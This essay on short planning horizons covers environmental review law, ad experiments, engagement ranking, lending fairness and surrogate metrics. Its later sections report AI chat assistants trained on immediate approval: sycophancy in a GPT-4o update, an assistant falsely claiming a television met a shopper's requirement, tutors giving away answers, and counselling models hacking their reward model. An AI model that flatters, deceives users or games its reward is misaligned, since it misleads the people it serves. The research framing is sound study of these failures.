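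A place-based case can also lead officials to assess more projects together but consider effects on fewer people. If a new business park only attracts employers from the next town, the case for it will look strong locally even though the country gains nothing. Under the 2026 Green Book, officials should consider significant effects elsewhere even when a proposal concerns a single area, but a team whose task is to make the case for its own area has little reason to look hard for them.

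### The case for a narrow review

Wide assessments take time and money, and they depend on forecasts of what other people will do. In the example of the undeveloped site, the chance to learn was worth 4, so a study costing more than that would not be worth commissioning. If delay reduced the value of later development from 8 to 2, learning would be worth only 1.

Poor forecasts reduce the value of waiting further. If the town's forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 12, and the chance to learn is worth 2. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 10, no more than deciding today.

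The US Supreme Court addressed the question of scope on 29 May 2025 in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, bound for refineries in states such as Louisiana and Texas. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. As Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains, the Board accepted that the line would increase oil production and estimated the emissions from burning the fuel, but did not analyse the effects of the extra drilling and refining in detail. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court set aside the statement and the Board's approval of the railway.

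The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that NEPA is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). On this reading, judges should ask whether the agency's final decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, and give agencies "substantial deference" on the breadth and depth of their environmental reviews.

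The majority also held that the Board did not have to study projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. The Board had no power over drilling or refining, and railways must carry any lawful goods. An agency is not responsible for an effect just because it is foreseeable. According to SCOTUSblog, Kavanaugh also argued that the demands of the review process had meant that fewer projects were finished, or even started, and that the rest cost more.

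Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result with a simpler argument. She reasoned that the Board did not need to study effects at the wells and refineries because it could not lawfully have refused the railway on account of them. She criticised the majority for relying on policy considerations.

Supporters of the ruling say it corrected a real abuse. Two attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation argue in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that lower courts had turned a duty to publish information into an often fatal obstacle to federal projects. Columbia Law School's commentary disputes the size of the burden. Agencies already won most NEPA cases, and one study it cites found that opponents took only one in 450 NEPA decisions to court between 2001 and 2013. That figure understates the pressure on large projects, because most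 NEPA decisions are brief exemptions for minor actions. It also leaves out the time agencies spend on longer statements to try to avoid lawsuits.

The commentary also criticises the majority's reasoning. Earlier rulings had called for extra deference on some matters, such as scientific predictions, but this one extended it to almost every choice an agency makes in a review. The majority borrowed proximate cause from accident law to limit which effects count, a use the commentary finds somewhat incoherent.

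Sotomayor's argument about the Board is hard to fault, since information is worth nothing to a decision-maker who cannot act on it. But it does not solve Kahn's problem. One body approves the track, others approve the wells and the refineries, and each can correctly say that the rest is outside its powers. A longer statement from the Board would not have changed this division of powers, although it might have informed Congress or the public. Only a body with authority over more than one part of the oil scheme could weigh the whole scheme against its harms.

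Some agencies do have that authority. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for drilling, must by law consider the interests of future generations. Columbia Law School's commentary argues that courts should still expect it to count the emissions from the fuel. The majority itself accepted that a project's effects can reach beyond its site or appear years later, and that an agency may sometimes have to consider a neighbouring project, such as a housing development built at the same time as the ski resort next to it.

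## Evidence from ranking, advertising and lending

Companies that run websites routinely use A/B tests, in which they randomly show some users the existing version of a page (A) and others a changed version (B), then compare how the two groups behave. Many tests end after days or weeks, so a company that adopts every winning version may be choosing with a short planning horizon.

### How users learn to ignore ads

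Adding ads to a page usually brings in more clicks at first, but over the following months, people who keep seeing poor ads may stop looking at them. Researchers at Google call this "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they measured it.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer does not work well, because the immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other system updates, and this variation can hide the slower effect of learning. The team found it practically impossible to correct for the variation statistically, so it changed the experiment instead.

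The first change was to add a "post-period". After several months on different versions, both groups see version A, so any remaining difference in behaviour comes from what they saw earlier. If users who always had two ads per page click 10 times per hundred pages, and users who previously had four now click 8 times, the second group has become 20 per cent less willing to click.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team also developed a design that tracks learning day by day. It identifies users by their cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. One group of cookies gets version B every day. Each day, the researchers also pick new cookies from a large pool that almost always gets version A, and show them version B for that day only. Comparing the two groups each day shows how users' behaviour changes as they get used to version B.

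The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 10 per cent immediately, but learning eventually makes users 15 per cent less willing to click. Clicks end up 6.5 per cent below their original level (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). A test that stopped after a fifth of the learning, when users were only 3 per cent less willing to click, would show a gain of almost 7 per cent (1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067).

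Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that Google users' willingness to click ads depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, and of the pages those ads led to. Each study of this learning took about three months, so the team built a model to predict it from measures available sooner. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for these effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

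A longer horizon helped here without any change in the objective, because ads that annoyed users also reduced Google's clicks. The account comes from Google staff and gives no revenue figures. The experiments also could not measure the effects on advertisers and other websites or how they responded.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of ads on users varies. Huang and colleagues (2018) varied the number of audio ads on Pandora, a music service, for 21 months. More ads reduced listening but also led more people to pay for a subscription, so the company gained revenue from some of the listeners it annoyed. By contrast, Sahni and Zhang (2024) found that search engine users who saw 17 per cent fewer ads were less satisfied than those who saw the usual number.

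Collis describes a more direct test of welfare in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. For years, Facebook showed no ads to a small random group of users. Collis and colleagues measured how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook, and found no significant difference between users who saw ads and users who didn't. Either the ads bothered people little, or they brought benefits that made up for the annoyance.

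### Engagement and what users say they want

Clicks and viewing time measure what people do, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

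The table shows the difference between the engagement-based list and the chronological one, measured in standard deviations of the ratings of chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
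| Whether the reader wants such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. It therefore raised engagement while showing people political tweets they wanted less. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection, so the study does not show that the ranking made their feeds worse overall.

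Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based list, but mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Asking users what they want thus adds their preferences to the objective, but not those of the people whom the tweets attack. When the researchers chose the less hostile of equally wanted tweets, hostility fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the user's own side.

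The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study measured their reactions at one point in time. Guess and colleagues (2023) changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for some users and found no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. Neither study could detect whether ranking changes what people write.

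Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can also improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Retention matters to the company, but it is only indirect evidence that users are better off.

Allcott and colleagues (2025) measured well-being directly in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only one week, self-reported mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. These effects are small, and they come from giving up a platform, so they do not show how much of any harm is due to ranking.

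### Longer visits, less benefit

A platform can make users worse off even if its designers want to help them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

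In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, an impulsive "system 1" moves on to the next with probability p, whatever the user would prefer on reflection. Otherwise, a thoughtful "system 2" decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until it loses interest, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W to the user elsewhere.

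On average, system 2 is interested for 1/(1−q) items, and system 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1−p). The average length of a visit and the user's net benefit are therefore

length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − Wp/(1−p)

System 2 foresees all this and stays away if the benefit would be negative. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
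|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as the user will accept | 0.909 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

Two of these changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other eliminates it. A platform that measures only visit length cannot distinguish them. Tracking return visits would not help either, because this user comes back whenever the expected benefit is positive, however small. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop using, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits.

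Content that is hard to stop may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p, so that v rises with p. The benefit then climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68 and falls to zero at p = 0.95, where visits are longest. As on the platform with four attributes, welfare rises and then falls as the proxy increases.

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory and did not measure how often real platforms reach the harmful range. They assume that users correctly predict how much they will benefit from a visit, which stops the benefit from falling below zero. Users who underestimate their own impulsiveness could keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off. A far-sighted platform that maximises engagement would avoid driving users away, but it would have no reason to give them more benefit than is needed to keep them coming back.

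### Loans that lower credit scores

Some objectives include more than profit but still omit delayed effects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores. Demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The rule is meant to help the disadvantaged group, but a borrower's credit score falls if they default.

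In the paper's simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If ρ is the probability of repayment, the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1−ρ)

which is positive when ρ is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan makes a profit only when ρ is above 4/5. It therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help, but it does not make loans that lower the borrower's expected score.

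Suppose group A has 100 people, of whom 30 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75 per cent chance and 50 have a 40 per cent chance. Group B has 900 people, of whom 810 have a 90 per cent chance and 90 have a 40 per cent chance. The bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default.

| Lending rule | Loans to group A | Bank's expected profit | Average score change in group A |
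|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 30 | 420 | +15.8 |
| Lend to equal shares of both groups | 90 | 335 | −4.5 |
| Raise group A's average score as much as possible | 50 | 415 | +19.5 |

Under the equal-shares rule, the bank does best by lending to 90 per cent of each group. Cutting the share would lose many profitable loans in group B, so the bank accepts 40 bad loans in group A. Those borrowers lose 60 points each on average, which outweighs the gains of the other 50 borrowers in the group. The last rule, which Liu and colleagues propose as an alternative, helps group A most and costs the bank only 5. It requires the bank to predict how loans will affect people's scores.

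Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and the rule did not lower their average score. Equal opportunity, a rule that requires the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group, did not lower Black borrowers' average score in either case, although the team proves that it can do so in others.

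The credit scores were real, but the lending policies and the score changes of 75 and 150 points were assumptions. The study covered one round of lending, and a credit score is only a proxy for a borrower's welfare. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness rules are more likely to help if a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, because the rules restore some of the lending the bank wrongly withholds.

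Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy could also benefit the lender. Lending to someone just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing in expected profit today, and if repaying the loan makes that person a safer customer, it can raise profit later. They prove that if this future gain is large enough, and fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, then giving fairness no weight is never the best choice. Some fairer policy does at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. The result needs further conditions when fairness means equalising the groups, because the lender can also comply by turning away people from the better-off group.

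However, the lender's later gain can come from harm to borrowers. Suppose the lender wants only to minimise mistakes, and treats refusing a good borrower as being as bad as accepting a bad one. If an applicant has a 50 per cent chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whether it lends or refuses. If a loan raises that chance to 60 per cent after repayment and lowers it to 30 per cent after default, the lender's future error rate will be 40 or 30 per cent, an average of 35. The lender makes fewer mistakes, but the applicant's average chance of repaying has fallen to 45 per cent. Two-thirds of the lender's gain comes from applicants who defaulted and became easier to reject. A lender that considered only today's mistakes would have no reason to prefer this loan to a refusal, but it would have one if it also considered future mistakes.

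### Predicting a delayed outcome from early signals

A company that waited a year for the result of every test would get few results. Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which predicts the delayed outcome from several early signals. The index resembles the reading service's estimate of a trusting user's value, which let the service plan well while looking only one day ahead.

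Suppose a news site wants to know whether a new layout will keep more subscribers for a year. In past records, 60 per cent of subscribers who visited on at least three days in their first week stayed for the year, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The new layout raises the share of these frequent visitors from 50 to 60 per cent. The predicted retention rate therefore rises from 40 per cent to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per cent.

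*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The company must assign the layouts at random, or at least leave no hidden differences between the groups. The layout must affect retention only through the early signals ("surrogacy"), and those signals must predict retention in the new test as they did in the past ("comparability").

Surrogacy fails if the layout increases visits by nagging people. If irritation cuts retention among frequent visitors to 50 per cent, the true retention rate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 per cent, so the layout loses subscribers although the index predicts a gain. Adding a measure of irritation, such as how many people turn off notifications, could correct the index. Comparability fails if a new competitor makes even frequent visitors more likely to leave.

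Hidden differences between the people in past records can also be misleading. Keen readers visit often and renew their subscriptions, so visits may seem to cause more renewals than they do. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme form, the surrogate paradox. For example, a change might make 80 loyal subscribers read five more hours a month and 20 wavering ones read one hour less. Average reading time would rise by 3.8 hours a month, but retention might fall because only the wavering subscribers were likely to leave.

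*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, describes a simpler method called an "autosurrogate". The company uses the short-term effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as its estimate of the long-term effect. No positive conversion factor could have predicted the result in the earlier example of extra ads, where a short-term gain of almost 7 per cent became a loss of 6.5 per cent.

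Companies have had some success with better surrogates. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect of the company's targeting. By contrast, a policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes from experience at Netflix that running more, shorter tests is probably worth some loss of reliability.

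Both studies evaluate surrogates by how well they serve the company, which is a separate question from whether users are better off.

### Learning at several time scales

A system that can predict a delayed outcome still may not be able to determine which of its thousands of daily choices to change. A video service might observe millions of clicks for every few thousand subscription renewals, and those renewals are too few for it to learn from scratch how to rank each video. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) divides the problem between two or more levels.

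The lower level uses the plentiful clicks to learn a small family of reasonable ranking policies. One might rank purely by expected clicks, another might demote suspected clickbait, and a third might favour variety. The upper level uses the scarce long-term data to learn which of these policies suits each type of user. In a numerical example, clicks are enough to learn 49 of a policy's 50 parameters well, so the system needs about 98 per cent less long-term data than if it learned everything at the upper level.

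The team tested the method in three simulations: a chat assistant, a system that suggested cuisines, and a video recommender based on real viewing records. In the video test, they trained the system on 7,829 users and tested it on 1,174 others. It achieved a higher return rate but fewer clicks than a policy that maximised clicks. In the cuisine test, they added a third level for even slower feedback. Optimising the slowest measure gave the best long-term result, with little loss on the faster ones.

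These results are weaker evidence than Google's experiments on real users. Rastogi and colleagues designed the video simulation so that return visits depended on tastes that clicks did not reveal, which gave their method an advantage. They have not yet published results from a real service. The method also treats each user's situation as independent of the system's earlier choices, so it can miss harm that takes longer to appear than the slowest measure it uses.

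The choice of measure at the upper level matters as much as the delay before measuring. A reading service that learned from monthly renewals would still give users the habit-forming feed if it kept them subscribed. The service could instead learn from a monthly survey of how users feel about the time they spent, but it would then depend on honest and accurate answers.

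## Chat assistants trained on immediate approval

Chat assistants learn largely from people's opinions, not their clicks, but people usually give those opinions as soon as they have read a reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score, r. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

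1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores one point more than another should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

### A conversation as a series of one-step problems

The state in this problem is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's reply, and the reward is the reply's score. The user's next message is part of the next state. In ordinary RLHF, the training episode ends after one reply, so the total reward doesn't include the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Raising the discount factor γ would not change this, because there are no later rewards to discount.

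Suppose a user wants help with a wedding speech. The assistant can write a draft at once, which raters score at 7, or ask how the speaker knows the couple, which they score at 4. If it writes the draft, the user spends three turns correcting it and ends up with a speech worth 6. If it asks the question, its next reply, once the user has answered, is a speech worth 9. Training on single replies still favours the draft, because raters score it 3 points higher than the question.

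Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that an assistant can score highly at every turn without producing a good conversation. For example, it can write a helpful introduction and a helpful conclusion that do not belong in the same article.

Approval differs from a click because a rater can think ahead. Someone who rates advice about a television is partly predicting whether they will like the television. MONA relies on an overseer's predictions in the same way. But a person who asks for advice often knows little beyond what the assistant has just told them, so the assistant can earn a high rating by making them more optimistic without improving the outcome.

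### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

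OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the combined reward favours flattery when 3w > 2(1−w), or w > 0.4. Starting from w = 0, three changes that each add 0.15 would all pass if developers tested them separately, but together they would bring w to 0.45. The developers would then have bracketed narrowly as well as using a reward with a short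 horizon.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test was a weak check because it recorded much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

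OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some volunteers try certain models early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would discourage flattery only if users came to regret it. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes, so the episode is better evidence about the tests than about the exact cause.

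### Why people approve of flattery

Controlled experiments show more clearly which behaviour approval rewards. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than human advisers did. The team also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

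The team then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a flattering or a more critical assistant. The table shows the effect of flattery.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
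| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on their ratings would therefore make its assistant more flattering, and a company that looked further ahead and maximised return visits would have the same incentive. The harm falls partly on the other person in the dispute, who doesn't rate the replies. Flattering replies mentioned that person and their perspective less often than critical replies did.

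Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose disputes with fairly low stakes. They measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the experiments do not show how many people later failed to apologise.

### Rating advice after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see every product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper's true utility is

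- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one case, a shopper was choosing among three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and its listing did not state its resolution. Buying the $1,438 set gave a utility of 1, and buying the $1,860 set gave 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set also had 8K resolution, and the shopper bought it. An assistant trained on later ratings recommended the $1,438 set.

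Liang and colleagues used a large language model to simulate shoppers. Each simulated shopper talked to the assistants of two shops and chose the service it preferred, either straight after the conversations or after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as assistants. The results below are for one of those models, with satisfaction measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

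| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, outcomes from a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings raised both, although satisfaction ended well below the level the assistant had reached by making false claims. The team found the same conflict between immediate satisfaction and utility in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

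Next, 200 people shopped with assistants of each kind.

| Outcome | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have judged the two assistants equally good. The study shows that real people fall for the same false claims as simulated ones. It is weaker evidence about how people shop with their own money, because the participants chose from a short menu of questions and received prewritten answers.

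### Why an imperfect simulator can be enough

The method uses a model to simulate what happens after the advice, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical. The simulation does not have to be very accurate. An immediate rating depends on what the shopper believes about the product, which the assistant's words shape. The simulator generates the outcome without access to the conversation, so those words can affect the outcome only by changing what the shopper buys.

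Suppose the simulator reports the wrong outcome 20 per cent of the time. Shoppers then see a good result 80 per cent of the time after buying a suitable television and 20 per cent of the time after buying an unsuitable one. Honest advice still earns better ratings on average, as it would at any error rate below 50 per cent. This explains why even the assistant's own, weaker model gave a positive utility in the experiment.

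The argument works better for random errors in the simulator than for consistent ones. If the simulator always overrated one brand, the assistant could earn high ratings by recommending that brand, however honestly it described the features.

The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is wrong by at most

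γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, total utility is at most 10. The possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

Hindsight ratings also can't reflect what the shopper never finds out. In another case, the shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the $950 and $770 models both had them. An assistant that had learned from hindsight ratings presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. After buying it, the shopper learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper model would have met the same need for $180 less. The team also tested a version in which the rater has full information about every option, which would expose this omission, but real customers seldom get that information.

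### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues also simulate the future, but theirs is the rest of the conversation. A language model plays a user who has a goal in mind and has not fully explained it. For each possible reply, the system simulates several ways the conversation might continue, scores each one and takes the average. The score is

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

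Length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets the length penalty, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. In the wedding example, the assistant's question would now get credit for the speech that follows it.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, this way. They compared the result with the original model and with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions.

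| Task and measure | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code, programs that pass tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

When a simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words, the original model wrote one that also deleted common words. The user objected, but the final program still failed. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its program passed every test.

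A test on document editing provides the best evidence that looking ahead made the difference. Applying the same score to the immediate reply alone gave worse results than using any of the simulated continuations.

In a further experiment, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner than with the original model. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

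The trained model sometimes asks for clarification unnecessarily. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent. Rewarding engagement over many turns could also encourage an assistant to prolong the conversation, though the length penalty discourages this.

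### A tutor that gives away the answer

A finished document is a good sign that a writing assistant has helped, but finished homework is a poor sign that a tutor has, because the tutor may have done the work. An earlier method for training AI tutors tested a simulated student on the same problem after the lesson. The student could still see the whole conversation, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise the student's mark was to state the answer.

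Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their student is a language model that does not change during training. It attempts a new problem 16 times before the lesson and 16 times after it. The new problem needs the same method as the one in the lesson but has different numbers or a different story. In the second test the student can see its own side of the conversation, but a placeholder hides everything the tutor said. When the student improves, the learning gain is

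(success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

A student who solves 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 10 of 16 afterwards has a gain of 0.5.

A tutor trained on this test still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of dialogues, even though doing so should be useless under the test. Macina and colleagues then added a fixed penalty, which the tutor received if another language model judged that it had said anything incorrect or given away the solution. With this penalty, the share fell to 31 per cent.

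The learning gain was almost the same with the gates (0.25) as without them (0.23), so the simulated student did about equally well whether or not the tutor gave the answer away. The new test removed the reward for giving the answer away but added no penalty for it, so nothing in training discouraged the habit. The optimiser on the platform that drove community well-being to zero gained from the damage, but this case shows that a harm left out of the objective can persist even when nothing rewards it.

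The reward did not specify any teaching technique, so the techniques that became more common are ones that helped the tutor earn it. In the largest model, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9 to 22 per cent of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23 to 41 per cent. On one benchmark, an automatic scorer rated this tutor's replies above a human teacher's 89 per cent of the time, up from 82 per cent before training.

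After training, the tutor no longer used support fading, education researchers' term for the way good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone. It never set independent work. Each training episode covered a single problem, and fading helps students on later problems, after the episode has ended. Longer episodes might bring the technique back, but each would require more simulation.

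The comparison with and without gates used one training run of a 4-billion-parameter model, and no human students took part. A simulated student also has no feelings and no memory from one lesson to the next, so the study cannot show whether children would learn more.

### The limits of longer training conversations

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that training a counselling assistant on several turns was not enough to solve the problems of single-reply training. Their reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. They tracked the assistant's quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations.

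During training on single replies, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The assistant had learned habits that the reward model scored highly. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent.

In multi-turn training, the assistant wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of their scores. The reward model's input now included the assistant's earlier replies, so it might have penalised the repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Averaging four scores lengthens the horizon, but the same reward model produces all four, and it is still a proxy.

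The team also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the bad habits, but the decline happened again, mostly through new habits. A second language model did help. It read samples of replies during training and wrote penalties for suspicious patterns, though these penalties can only target habits that have already appeared. With the penalties, the assistant finished at 3.84 after training on single replies, and its scores also stayed high in the multi-turn version.

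Simulating further ahead can make it harder to tell what a single reply did. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an emotional support assistant on how much a simulated user's state had improved one, two or three turns after each reply. Two turns worked best, because one turn missed delayed effects and three mixed in the effects of later replies. Agents that plan with an inaccurate model face a similar trade-off.

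Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three turns and found that longer ones generally did better, but they settled on two because of the cost of simulation. Noise also limits how far ahead such methods can detect effects. If every turn adds the same amount of independent random variation, detecting an effect 20 turns later takes ten times as many simulated conversations as detecting an equal effect two turns later. Advice about a marriage or a career may take months to show its effects.

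### The case for a well-being mode

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that providers offer at least one widely available opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Immediate preference would remain the objective for work such as coding and summarising, where people can quickly tell whether a reply is good.

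The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply is reasonable by itself, but over several weeks the replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. Rating each reply separately would not measure this effect.

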